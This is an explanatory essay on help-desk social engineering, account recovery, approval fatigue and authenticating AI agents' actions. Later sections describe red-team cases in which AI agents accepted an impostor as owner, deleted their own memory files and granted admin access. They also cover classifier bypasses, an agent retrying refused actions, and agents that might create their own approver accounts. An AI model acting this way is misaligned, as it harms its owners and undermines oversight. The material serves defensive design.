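Scattered Spider is a loose group of English-speaking criminals who steal companies' data and demand ransoms. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with Canadian, Australian and British agencies and updated in July 2025, describes how its members get past help desks:

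1. They collect an employee's personal details from social media, company websites and leaked databases. They may also persuade a phone company to move the employee's number to their own SIM card.
2. They call the help desk to learn what it requires for a password reset.
3. They call employees and the help desk again to collect those particular answers.
4. They call as the employee and ask the help desk to reset the password, or to move the second factor to a device they control.
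5. Once inside, they register authenticators of their own.

By the fourth step, the attackers know what the help desk will ask. The agencies recommend phishing-resistant authentication, which protects the login but doesn't stop a help desk from replacing the authenticator. They also recommend training staff about fraudulent calls, but give no procedure for checking who is calling.

### Clorox, Co-op, Marks and Spencer, and MGM

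Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk from 2013 to 2023, alleging that Cognizant's staff reset passwords without checking who was calling. CPO Magazine reports that the same attacker allegedly made three such calls over two days in August 2023. The complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls, according to Carrier Management (2025). In one, the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offers to provide one.

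*After $380M hack, Clorox sues its "service desk" vendor* describes the procedure that Clorox says Cognizant should have followed. Under that procedure, the agent first sends the caller to a self-service reset tool. If that isn't possible, the agent asks for the manager's name and the employee's user name, resets the password, and emails both the employee and the manager. According to CISO2CISO, Clorox also alleges that its service desk manager requested an updated procedure in February 2023 and that Cognizant eventually confirmed it had "educated the team".

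Clorox puts its loss at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility, says it reasonably performed a narrow help-desk contract, and blames Clorox's "inept internal cyber security system" (quoted in Cyber Daily). In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

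Even the procedure Clorox describes was weak. A caller can find out a manager's name and a user name in advance. The email to the manager would have been more useful, but only if the manager had read it in time. The email to the employee might have reached only the attacker, who could have controlled the mailbox by then.

The chief digital officer of Co-op, a British food retailer, told the House of Commons' Business and Trade Sub-Committee that in April 2025 attackers impersonated an employee, answered several of the help desk's security questions correctly and had the employee's account reset. They began misusing it about an hour later. Co-op's systems raised an alarm within minutes, and its staff prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware, but the attackers copied members' names and contact details. Co-op took about two weeks to restore service. Its witnesses gave no figure for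 the loss.

Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer, testified on the same day (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *UK economic security*, 2025). He said attackers got into the retailer's systems on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation", which also involved a third party. They did more than ask for a new password, he said: "They appeared as an individual, with their details." When describing the entry, he didn't specify what the attackers requested or which check failed. The company discovered the attackers two days later. It estimated that it would lose £300 million in profit, before insurance and other recoveries.

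MGM Resorts, a casino company, is the best-known case, but the call to its help desk is poorly documented. Press reports in 2023 said that the caller had posed as an employee. MGM told investors what the attack cost but did not describe the request or the failed check. S&P Global (2023) reports that MGM expected the attack to reduce quarterly earnings at its US properties by $100 million, about a tenth of their earnings in the same quarter a year earlier. MGM also had less than $10 million in one-time costs.

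### The cases of 2026 and cloned voices

Courts were still dealing with the group's attacks in 2026. In June, two men aged 18 and 20 pleaded guilty over a 2024 attack on Transport for London (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*). US prosecutors allege that the older man and other members carried out 120 intrusions, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. In July, *Юный возраст не спас от экстрадиции* (Antipov, 2026) reported the extradition of a 19-year-old accused of stealing a luxury jeweller's data in an attack that began with one call to technical support.

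The joint advisory doesn't list cloned voices among the group's methods, and attackers may rarely need them against a large help desk. An agent who serves thousands of employees doesn't know what each one sounds like, so a caller with the right answers can use any plausible voice. Cloning is a greater danger at the bookkeeper's company, where the director would recognise her voice and might trust it. Neither the director nor the bank should accept a familiar voice as proof of identity.

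### NIST's recovery rules

Temoshok and colleagues recognise four ways to recover an account:

| Method | How it works | Limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved code | The owner keeps a random code of at least 64 bits offline, for example on paper | Works once | Anyone who finds the paper can use it |
| Issued code | The service sends at least six digits to an address on file | 10 minutes by text or voice, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous US | Anyone who controls the phone number or mailbox can use it |
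| Recovery contact | The service sends a code to someone the owner chose earlier | Up to 24 hours longer than an issued code | An attacker can deceive the contact |
| Repeated identity proofing | The service checks the person's identity again, as strictly as it did at first | Only for accounts whose owner the service has already identified | Forged documents or generated video may pass |

To recover an account that can reach AAL2, the owner has to provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods, provide one code and a working authenticator, or repeat identity proofing. A service may also offer recovery through a support agent if it has analysed the risk and documented the method.

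The same rules apply to most accounts that can reach AAL3. But if the owner proved their identity in person at NIST's strictest level, they must match the biometric sample the service took then to recover the account.

For the other AAL3 accounts, recovery is easier to attack than the login. An attacker can't copy the bookkeeper's hardware key, but could use a fake recovery page to get both a saved code and an emailed one from her. The attacker could then enter them on the real site and register a new key. NIST notes that recovery may involve long waits but sets no minimum wait, so a service that handles payments should add its own protections.

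### A stricter procedure for the help desk

A company can combine NIST's rules with checks that a well-prepared caller can't pass just by knowing the right answers:

1. The help desk suspends the lost authenticator at once. NIST asks for only one factor to report a loss, because leaving a stolen authenticator active usually does more harm than suspending one by mistake.
2. The agent hangs up and calls a number already on file, which nobody has changed recently. The impostor then has to answer that phone. This can fail if the attacker has taken over the number, so the call back can't be the only check.
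3. The agent finds the employee's manager in the staff directory and asks them to confirm the request. The manager should see the employee in person if possible. If the caller supplied the manager's number, an accomplice could answer.
4. The employee provides two recovery codes or repeats identity proofing. A persuasive story is no substitute for either.
5. The service notifies the manager and every address on file, and explains how to stop the recovery. NIST requires services to support at least two addresses for such notices, which helps when an attacker controls one of them.
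6. The employee registers a new authenticator with a one-time code, and the service deletes the lost one. The agent never reads out a password.
7. For a day, the employee can read records and prepare drafts, but can't make payments or change suppliers or security settings. The owner has that time to respond to the notice.

The Co-op attack shows why the seventh step matters. The attackers used the account an hour after the reset, so a notice alone would have helped only if the real employee had read it within that hour. A one-day wait gives the employee a much better chance of reading it in time. Someone on holiday could still miss the notice, but the manager's copy covers that case.

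If Clorox's account is right, training staff on a procedure isn't enough to make them follow it. Suppose 50,000 people use a company's systems, as at Marks and Spencer, and each needs a reset every two years. The help desk then handles about 100 resets per working day. If its staff follow the procedure 99% of the time, they still skip it about once a day, and an attacker can keep calling until that happens. The reset software should not issue an enrolment code until it has a record of every required check. Agents shouldn't be able to override this rule, even for a senior manager in a hurry, because attackers can pretend to be one.

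### A spare key instead of a phone call

NIST recommends that services encourage people to keep at least two separate means of authentication, so that fewer people need account recovery. If the bookkeeper loses one security key, she can log in with the other and register a replacement, without anyone at a help desk having to judge whether she is telling the truth. NIST treats this as adding an authenticator, which requires a login but no recovery codes.

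| | Second security key | Help desk |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | The key and its PIN | Enough information or persuasion to pass the checks |
| Can an attacker try from abroad? | Not without the key | Yes |
| Time to regain access | As long as it takes to fetch the key | From minutes to days |
| When it fails | The owner loses both keys or forgets the PIN | An agent accepts an impostor or rejects the owner |

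The second key doesn't remove the risk at the help desk, because an attacker can still call and claim that both keys are gone. It mainly improves security by letting the company make phone resets slow and strict without inconveniencing many people. For accounts that can send payments, the company could abolish remote resets and require the employee to come to the office.

The spare works only if the owner registered it with every service she needs before the loss. She should also log in with it once or twice a year, to find out early if it has stopped working or she has forgotten the PIN.

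### The bookkeeper's lost phone

Suppose the bookkeeper leaves her bag on a train on Tuesday evening. Her security key and the phone with the bank's app are in it. She calls the bank, which suspends the key and the app. On Wednesday morning she takes the spare key from the office safe, logs in with it and its PIN, deletes the lost key and sets up the app on a new phone. She can make payments again by about 9:15.

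If she had never registered a spare, she would have to go through recovery. In this example, the safe contains only a printed recovery code:

| Time | What happens | What she can do at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 18:30 | She borrows a phone and calls the bank. It suspends her app and key, ends her sessions and revokes her agent's tokens. | Nothing |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The bank calls her on the office landline, a number it already has on file. | Nothing |
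| Wednesday, 9:10 | The bank calls the director, who is in the office with her and confirms the request. | Nothing |
| Wednesday, 9:20 | She enters the printed code and one the bank emails to her. The bank notifies the director and every address on file. | Nothing |
| Wednesday, 9:30 | She registers a new key with a PIN, and the bank deletes the lost one. | Read and draft |
| Thursday, 9:30 | The one-day wait ends without an objection. | Pay existing suppliers |
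| Thursday, 9:40 | She reconnects her agent from the bank's website. | The agent can draft again |
| The following Wednesday, 9:30 | The bank lifts the remaining limits. | Change suppliers, with the director's approval |

When a customer has lost her phone, the bank must not call her mobile number, because whoever found the phone could answer. The bank also waits longer before letting her change a supplier's account number, since a false one can redirect many payments.

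She gets her payment rights back 39 hours after the first call. If 4,800 euros are due to Keller Print on Wednesday, she can draft the payment at 9:30 and the director can send it with the director's own key. A company where only one person can pay would find the wait much harder to accept, and would probably ask the bank for the same exception an impostor would request.

Now suppose an impostor makes the Tuesday call while the bookkeeper still has her phone and key. The bank suspends both, which inconveniences her, but when it calls the office on Wednesday, she says she has lost nothing, so the impostor gets no new key. NIST recommends lifting a suspension once the owner logs in with another valid authenticator and asks for the suspension to be lifted, so a spare key would also let her end it sooner.

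### People who can't get back in

Every added check also stops some honest people. Someone who loses a phone while moving house may have a new number, an outdated postal address on file and a recovery code in a box they can't find. If the service has never verified the person's identity, the only standard recovery methods under NIST's rules are a saved code, an issued code or a recovery contact.

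IDPro, an association of digital identity specialists, gives Reddit as an example of a service where a user who loses the password, the backup codes and every second-factor device loses the account for good. IDPro argues that the right approach to recovery can depend on the threat. Permanent loss may be acceptable for an anonymous discussion account, which the service can't connect to a named person, but it would be unacceptable for a pension or a company's bank account.

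Services that hold money or essential records need a last-resort way to recover an account, even if it is slow, such as a visit to a branch with an identity document. Fraud can happen in person too, but IDPro points out that it is much harder to commit at scale than online fraud. Services should also offer an alternative for people who can't travel or have no current document, perhaps a longer wait and confirmation by someone the service has already identified.

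Account recovery is easier for an employer, because it knows its staff and controls their accounts. If the bookkeeper loses every way to sign in, the director can have her old account closed and open a new one for her. The company keeps her payment history. Strict recovery can keep her from working for a few days, but it shouldn't lock her out permanently.

### Controlling the first enrolment

A new account needs separate protection because it has no earlier authenticator to check against. NIST normally requires an AAL2 login before someone adds an authenticator for use at AAL2. If the account has only a password, however, an AAL1 login is enough, so anyone who knows the password can register the account's first passkey.

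A software agent could also set up an account to approve its own changes. If the bookkeeper's agent manages users in the accounting service and reads the company's shared mailbox, it could create an account for a second approver, open the emailed setup link, and register a passkey using a program that falsely reports a touch and a PIN check. The next time the agent changes a supplier's account number, whether because of a planted instruction or to finish a blocked task, it could approve the change from the new account. Human intruders already use a similar method. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider's members create new identities inside companies they have broken into.

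The agent's credential must therefore not allow creating accounts, appointing approvers, issuing enrolment codes or resetting authenticators, and it shouldn't give access to any mailbox that receives setup links. For codes that connect a new device to an existing account, NIST allows one use within ten minutes and forbids sending them by email. A company can apply the same limits to new accounts.

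As with the bookkeeper's key, the director should watch each new approver register a key, and the service should check the key's attestation. The new account should have no approval rights until the director confirms the enrolment with a key that is already registered. This process can't cover the director's first key, so the bank should register that one only after checking the director's identity, preferably in a branch.

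Administrators should also look for existing accounts that have approval rights but no registered authenticator, such as the account of a manager who has never logged in, and disable them until their owners enrol in person.

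## Preventing approval by habit

A company can enrol the right approvers with the right keys and still lose money because an approver has stopped reading what she approves. This can result from security fatigue, a weariness that makes people give up on security decisions, or from habituation, a weakening response to something seen many times. Habituation can affect even someone who is rested and wants to be careful.

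### Security fatigue

Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues described security fatigue in 2016, using interviews with 40 ordinary computer users. The interviews took place in 2011 in Washington, D.C., and central Pennsylvania, according to the Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016). The interviewers didn't ask about fatigue, but it came up in 25 of the 40 interviews.

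NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* reports that study participants felt resigned and no longer in control. People in that state tend to avoid decisions, pick the easiest option or act on impulse. Many thought they were too unimportant for anyone to attack, and some left security to their bank or to someone with more experience. The researchers recommended giving people fewer security decisions, making the right choice easy and keeping the design consistent.

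Interviews like these show how people feel about security, but not how often a tired person approves a request she should refuse.

### Habituation

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

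Several of the same researchers then studied the effect over a longer period. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments. In the first, 15 people had their brains scanned and eye movements tracked for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, appearing with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. Brain responses and eye movements declined over each day and over the week, but less for the varying warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

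The second experiment measured behavior. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps from an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these four.

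| Warnings | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Kept changing | 87% | 76% |

The students knew the right answer, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. Some may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but both groups could learn that, so the 21-point gap between them probably comes from the changing appearance of the warnings. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so the bookkeeper, who approves almost three requests a day, could stop noticing hers too.

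A bank can't simply copy the animations, because customers would find a fake approval screen harder to recognise if the real one looked different every time. It could keep the layout fixed and change the colour only when a payment is unusual, for instance when it goes to a new account.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which getting used to ordinary notifications weakened people's response to security warnings. This can happen even when people can tell the two apart, though the effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different action. If the bookkeeper's agent notifies her each time it finishes one of her 31 weekly drafts, its approval requests shouldn't look like those notifications.

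### Login prompts in daily use

In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) studied login prompts at the University of California, Irvine, over nine months. After a user enters the right password, the Duo app on their phone shows a prompt with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. The logs covered 2,559 people, nearly all students. They took about 8 seconds on average to approve a prompt, excluding the slowest 5%. In a survey of 57 users, most found the prompts easy but annoying. Annoyed users hadn't spent longer on their prompts than the others, and a few complained about having to use Duo several times a day.

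The logs recorded 43,939 correct passwords and 42 denied requests, about one in 1,000. A student who approved every request without looking would probably have been right almost every time, and people easily form habits under those conditions. The logs don't show how many attacks took place, because a student could have approved an attacker's request or ignored it. Another 1,624 requests expired without an answer. Users who had failed to log in mostly said they didn't have their phone with them.

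### Push bombing and the Uber breach

Attackers can exploit the habit through push bombing, also called multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue. An attacker who has someone's password enters it repeatedly, and each attempt sends another approval request to the owner's phone. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) warns that attackers can generate hundreds of requests in a short time. The owner may approve one by accident, to make them stop, or because she thinks it came from her own login.

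Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes a September 2022 attack. The attacker obtained a contractor's password, probably by buying it after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one.

From there, the attacker got into several employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in company tools, including the chat service Slack. They posted a message to the whole company and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees an image. They also downloaded chat messages and data from a tool the finance team used to manage invoices. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or the systems behind its apps. It believed the attacker belonged to Lapsus$, a hacking group that had broken into several other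 technology companies that year.

Uber's account doesn't include the number of requests or the contractor's reason for accepting one, so the cause could have been weariness or a simple mistake.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose a person wrongly approves 2% of the requests she didn't start. The chance that she approves at least one grows with the number of requests:

```
chance of at least one approval = 1 - (1 - p)^n

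50 requests:  1 - 0.98^50 = 0.64
 3 requests:  1 - 0.98^3  = 0.06
```

The 2% is an assumption, but it isn't far-fetched. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accepted a simple approval request on the first try. The table shows the results for other rates:

| Chance of approving each request | 3 requests | 10 requests | 50 requests |
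|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |

The formula assumes that requests are independent, so a person's answer to one doesn't help predict her answer to the next. The real risk could be lower. If 2% of people approve everything and the other 98% never approve a request they didn't start, 50 requests succeed against only 2% of people, the same share as a single request. A person who has just refused a strange request may also be more careful with the next.

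The risk could also be higher, because people get tired. If the chance of approval is 2% for each of the first ten requests and 5% for each of the next forty, the chance that at least one is approved is about 90%. A cap of three requests would still hold the risk to 6%, because the attacker never reaches the later ones.

### Number matching

With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the person has to type into the app on her phone. Someone who is half asleep or irritated can't approve an attacker's request with a single tap, because the number is on the attacker's screen. According to Weinert, fatigue attacks stopped in customers' live systems when Microsoft combined number matching with a display of the app and location behind each request. His post gives no sample size, and Microsoft was promoting its own product. Microsoft has since turned on number matching by default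 for all users of its Authenticator app.

Having people type the number is important. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) tested a version in which the phone also displays a code, and the person only confirms that it matches the one on the login screen. The 65 participants each went through 24 logins and approved more than 95% of the genuine ones, but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Six-character codes worked no better than four-character ones. The participants weren't protecting their own accounts, so they may have been less careful than usual, but half is far too many for a check meant only to catch mismatches.

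Typing the correct number shows that the person approving a login has the number from that login's screen. She may not have started the login herself, since an attacker can read her the number over the phone or show it on a fake login page. A random guess at a two-digit number is right about once in 100 tries. Like other login proofs, the number also isn't tied to a payee or an amount.

### Caps, duplicates and reports

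A cap stops approval requests after the owner has refused or ignored a set number, such as three. In a simulation of flooded agent approvals by Kodathala and colleagues, limits reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

If the cap of three requests resets every morning, an attacker can send 51 requests in 17 days, which brings the risk of an approval back to 64%. Weinert recommends automatically requiring at-risk users to change their password, because repeated requests mean that the attacker knows it. A cap on each account also does little against an attacker with many users' passwords. If each request has a 2% chance of approval, sending three to each of 100 employees would get at least one approval 99.8% of the time, so the service should also watch for a burst of requests across the whole company.

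Locking the account completely would let anyone with the bookkeeper's password keep her from working. The service should instead stop sending requests to her phone and let her log in with her hardware key.

Merging duplicate requests helps when software resends the same one. If a connection fails and the agent submits the same payment three times, the bookkeeper's phone should show one request. The bank should merge requests only if they come from the same source and refer to the same stored operation. If it merged the bookkeeper's login with one that an attacker started a second later, a single tap would approve both.

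People also need an easy way to report a request they didn't make. "Deny" stops one login, while a button labelled "I didn't ask for this" could also alert security staff and block further requests. CISA advises organisations to investigate denied requests, since each one could mean a stolen password. At Irvine, that would have meant about one investigation a week for 2,559 users. Investigating every expired request would have added about six a day, so staff would need another reason to investigate those, such as an unfamiliar location.

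### Fewer prompts and passkeys

Asking less often is the most direct remedy for habituation. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing people a message more often cut the share who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. The bookkeeper's company has already made most of the possible reduction by requiring 13 approvals a week instead of 278, and fewer routine logins would also help. It can't remove every prompt, though, and the app store experiment suggests that even a few prompts a day lose some of their effect.

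CISA treats number matching as a temporary measure for organisations that can't yet use phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys. Passkeys prevent push bombing. When the bookkeeper logs in with a hardware key, the request goes to the computer the key is connected to. An attacker abroad who knows her password can't trigger a request there, so she has nothing to approve by mistake. The company must also turn off phone approvals for her login, or the attacker will use that method instead.

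A passkey doesn't help when the unwanted requests come from her own computer or from software she has authorised, including her agent.

### When an agent asks

Most of the Duo users in the survey approved one or two logins a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can prompt a developer for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes people avoiding the prompts by confining the agent to an isolated environment or switching off permission checks.

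*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

Careful people also approve actions by habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect that telling people about incidents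 will prevent this.

An agent can also wear its owner down with repeated requests, even without an attacker. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. So when the bookkeeper refuses a payment, the bank should block it however the agent presents it. Otherwise, her agent could split the payment or reword its description and ask again until she gives in.

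### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and concludes that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful requests. The bookkeeper handles 676 approval requests a year. If one is fraudulent and she catches it, her approval rate is 99.85%.

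Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, a figure Anthropic contrasts with the 97%. People seem to read the plans. But a developer may reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach, so the comparison doesn't prove that users neglect the prompts.

To test whether people approve requests by habit, someone has to include a request that is known to be bad. Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

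This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The testers were working in a test environment, though, and might have been more careful with their own files. The decline is consistent with habituation, but it may also have occurred because testers who read the least reached 50 prompts more often.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. It therefore isn't a sign of trust, and software that learns a user's preferences shouldn't treat 50 hurried approvals as permission for the next request.

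### An automatic approver

To prevent approval by habit, Anthropic has software review most actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

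Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Many users weren't reviewing anything, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

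The classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In a separate test, the British AI safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some attempts to exceed an agent's authority when instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

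An automatic approver is a good replacement for prompts that people would otherwise click through. It can't replace the bookkeeper's approval of a 4,800-euro payment, because it can't show that she was there or agreed to pay. Her company could use one to check the drafts and small payments that nobody approves now, and to stop suspicious large payments before her phone asks her to approve them.

She could also approve the week's seven large payments as one list, which would cut her 13 prompts to seven. People may read one list more carefully than seven separate requests, as developers seem to do with plans, but they could also miss one altered line among six correct ones. The bank should therefore make her approve any payment to a new or changed account separately.

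## Requiring a verified human for an AI agent's actions

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues proposed a two-part test for approvals of an AI agent's actions. An approval counts as a second factor only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it is bound to the exact action that runs.

Applying the first part means listing everything the agent can reach: its memory, its tools and their output, every channel it can read or write, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. The kind of factor alone doesn't determine whether the agent can use it. A code generator normally counts as something a person has, but an agent that can open the vault holding the generator's secret can generate the codes too.

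| Approval | Can a compromised agent produce it? | Does it commit to one action? |
|---|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's chat | Yes, if it or an accomplice can post there | No |
| A code sent to a mailbox the agent reads | Yes | Only if the bank ties the code to one payment |
| A code generator in a vault the agent can open | Yes, it can calculate the codes | No |
| A passkey on the agent's own computer | Possibly, because the agent may control the software around it | Only if the passkey signs the action's digest |
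| A passkey on the owner's phone | No, unless the agent also controls the phone or the account that syncs the passkey | Only if the passkey signs the action's digest |

Kodathala and colleagues reject the passkey on the agent's computer because they assume that a compromised agent controls the whole machine. Such an agent could wait until the bookkeeper is about to use the fingerprint reader, then show her a false payment. Their requirement is strict, since the reader would still stop the agent from approving a payment while she is away. Her hardware key and the bank's app on her phone meet the requirement, provided the agent can't control the phone. She can still approve a fraudulent payment even if the phone displays it correctly.

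### Agents that accepted a false owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Several attacks worked because the agents identified speakers by evidence that other people could supply.

In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation from the researcher's unchanged user ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent couldn't see the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access.

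In another case, the same agent asked the wrong person to confirm a destructive step. A researcher who didn't own the agent wanted it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked twice whether to go ahead, and the researcher said yes both times. The reset cut the agent off from its mail, but the email stayed on the provider's server.

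Two agents did better when a researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They didn't believe the email. But they checked its claim by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor in control of that account would also have said yes.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and newer models may be harder to fool. Storing the owner's user ID would have stopped the first attack on Discord, but not an attack through a stolen account. The bank avoids the problem if it checks the bookkeeper's signature itself instead of relying on an agent to judge who approved a payment.

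### Giving the agent its own identity

A stricter design starts with the agent's credentials. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures showing that only about 22% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while about 46% run them on shared API keys. A service that receives a shared key can't tell which agent sent a request, and anyone who copies the key can use it elsewhere. In the 2025 Nx attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

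Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes a design that would give agents something close to passkeys. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs requests for it. The agent can ask for a signature but never receives a key. The design uses four kinds of key:

| Key | Who or what holds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's ordinary passkey | Signs mandates and approvals |
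| Identity key | The authenticator's hardware | Identifies the authenticator |
| Credential key, one for each agent and service | The authenticator's hardware | Signs the agent's requests to that service |
| Evidence key | The authenticator's hardware | Signs the log |

A planted instruction might tell the agent to log in to a fake bank site. A passkey normally relies on the browser to supply the site's address. Here the agent's runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its connections, supplies the address from the live connection instead. The language model can't choose the address, and the authenticator has no key for the fake site.

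Each request also carries an assurance level, which describes how well the agent's keys are protected:

- **AL0:** ordinary software holds the keys.
- **AL1:** the keys are in the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or the agent has only a cloud identity.
- **AL2:** dedicated hardware holds the keys, but nothing isolates the rest of the computer's software. This is typical of a laptop.
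- **AL3:** the hardware protects the keys and also isolates the agent's code.

These levels are separate from NIST's AAL1 to AAL3, which rate a person's login. An agent at AL3 can still follow a planted instruction, because the level describes only where its code runs.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version, so nobody has measured its speed or tested whether people can use it. On a laptop, the authenticator has to identify which program is requesting a signature, and most operating systems offer no hardware-backed way to do that. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.

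### Writing a mandate

A mandate is a statement signed by a person that sets out what an agent may do, with limits and an expiry date. In Ganesan's design, the mandate specifies the agent's key, the minimum assurance level, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and whether the agent may delegate. The person signs a hash of the mandate with a passkey, so existing phones and security keys would work.

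A mandate for the bookkeeper's agent could look like this:

```
agent key:        [fingerprint of the agent's key for this bank]
minimum level:    AL2
service:          bank.example
may do alone:     read statements
                  draft payments
                  send up to 500 euros to an existing supplier
needs approval:   send more than 500 euros to an existing supplier
may delegate:     no
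expires:          7 January 2027
```

Changing a supplier's account number isn't on the list, so the agent can't do it even with her approval. She and the director handle those changes themselves.

The bank still has to enforce the limit of 2,000 euros in seven days for payments made without fresh authentication. The authenticator has access only to the requests it signs, so it would not count small payments that the bookkeeper makes by hand or through another agent.

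### Enforcing the mandate outside the agent

An agent that checks its own mandate may stop doing so if an attacker takes it over. Ganesan cites attacks on coding agents in which settings files in a code repository bypassed the agents' trust prompts. The authenticator therefore runs separately from the agent, and the service checks each request again before accepting it.

If a service can't check mandates, a company can put a gateway in front of it. The gateway holds the credentials for the service and forwards only permitted requests. The agent can bypass the gateway if it has another way in, such as a bank password in an old configuration file, so the company should find and revoke the agent's earlier credentials.

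For a payment of 4,800 euros to Keller Print, Ganesan's design would work as follows:

1. The agent asks the authenticator to sign the request, and the runtime supplies the bank's address.
2. The authenticator checks the mandate and finds that the payment needs approval.
3. It sends a summary of the payment to the bookkeeper's phone.
4. She approves with her passkey, which signs a hash of the request data, including the action, the bank's address and the bank's fresh challenge.
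5. The authenticator signs the request with the agent's key and attaches her signature.
6. The bank checks both signatures, the mandate, the assurance level and a counter that must rise with every request. It then issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

Two flags in the request replace the presence and verification flags of an ordinary passkey:

| Flag | Meaning | Reading a statement | Paying 4,800 euros |
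|---|---|---|---|
| `mb` | The action is within the mandate | Set | Set |
| `ha` | A person approved this action | Not set | Set |

The bank shouldn't trust `ha` by itself, since a faulty authenticator could set it. The bookkeeper's attached signature is the evidence, and it covers only this request.

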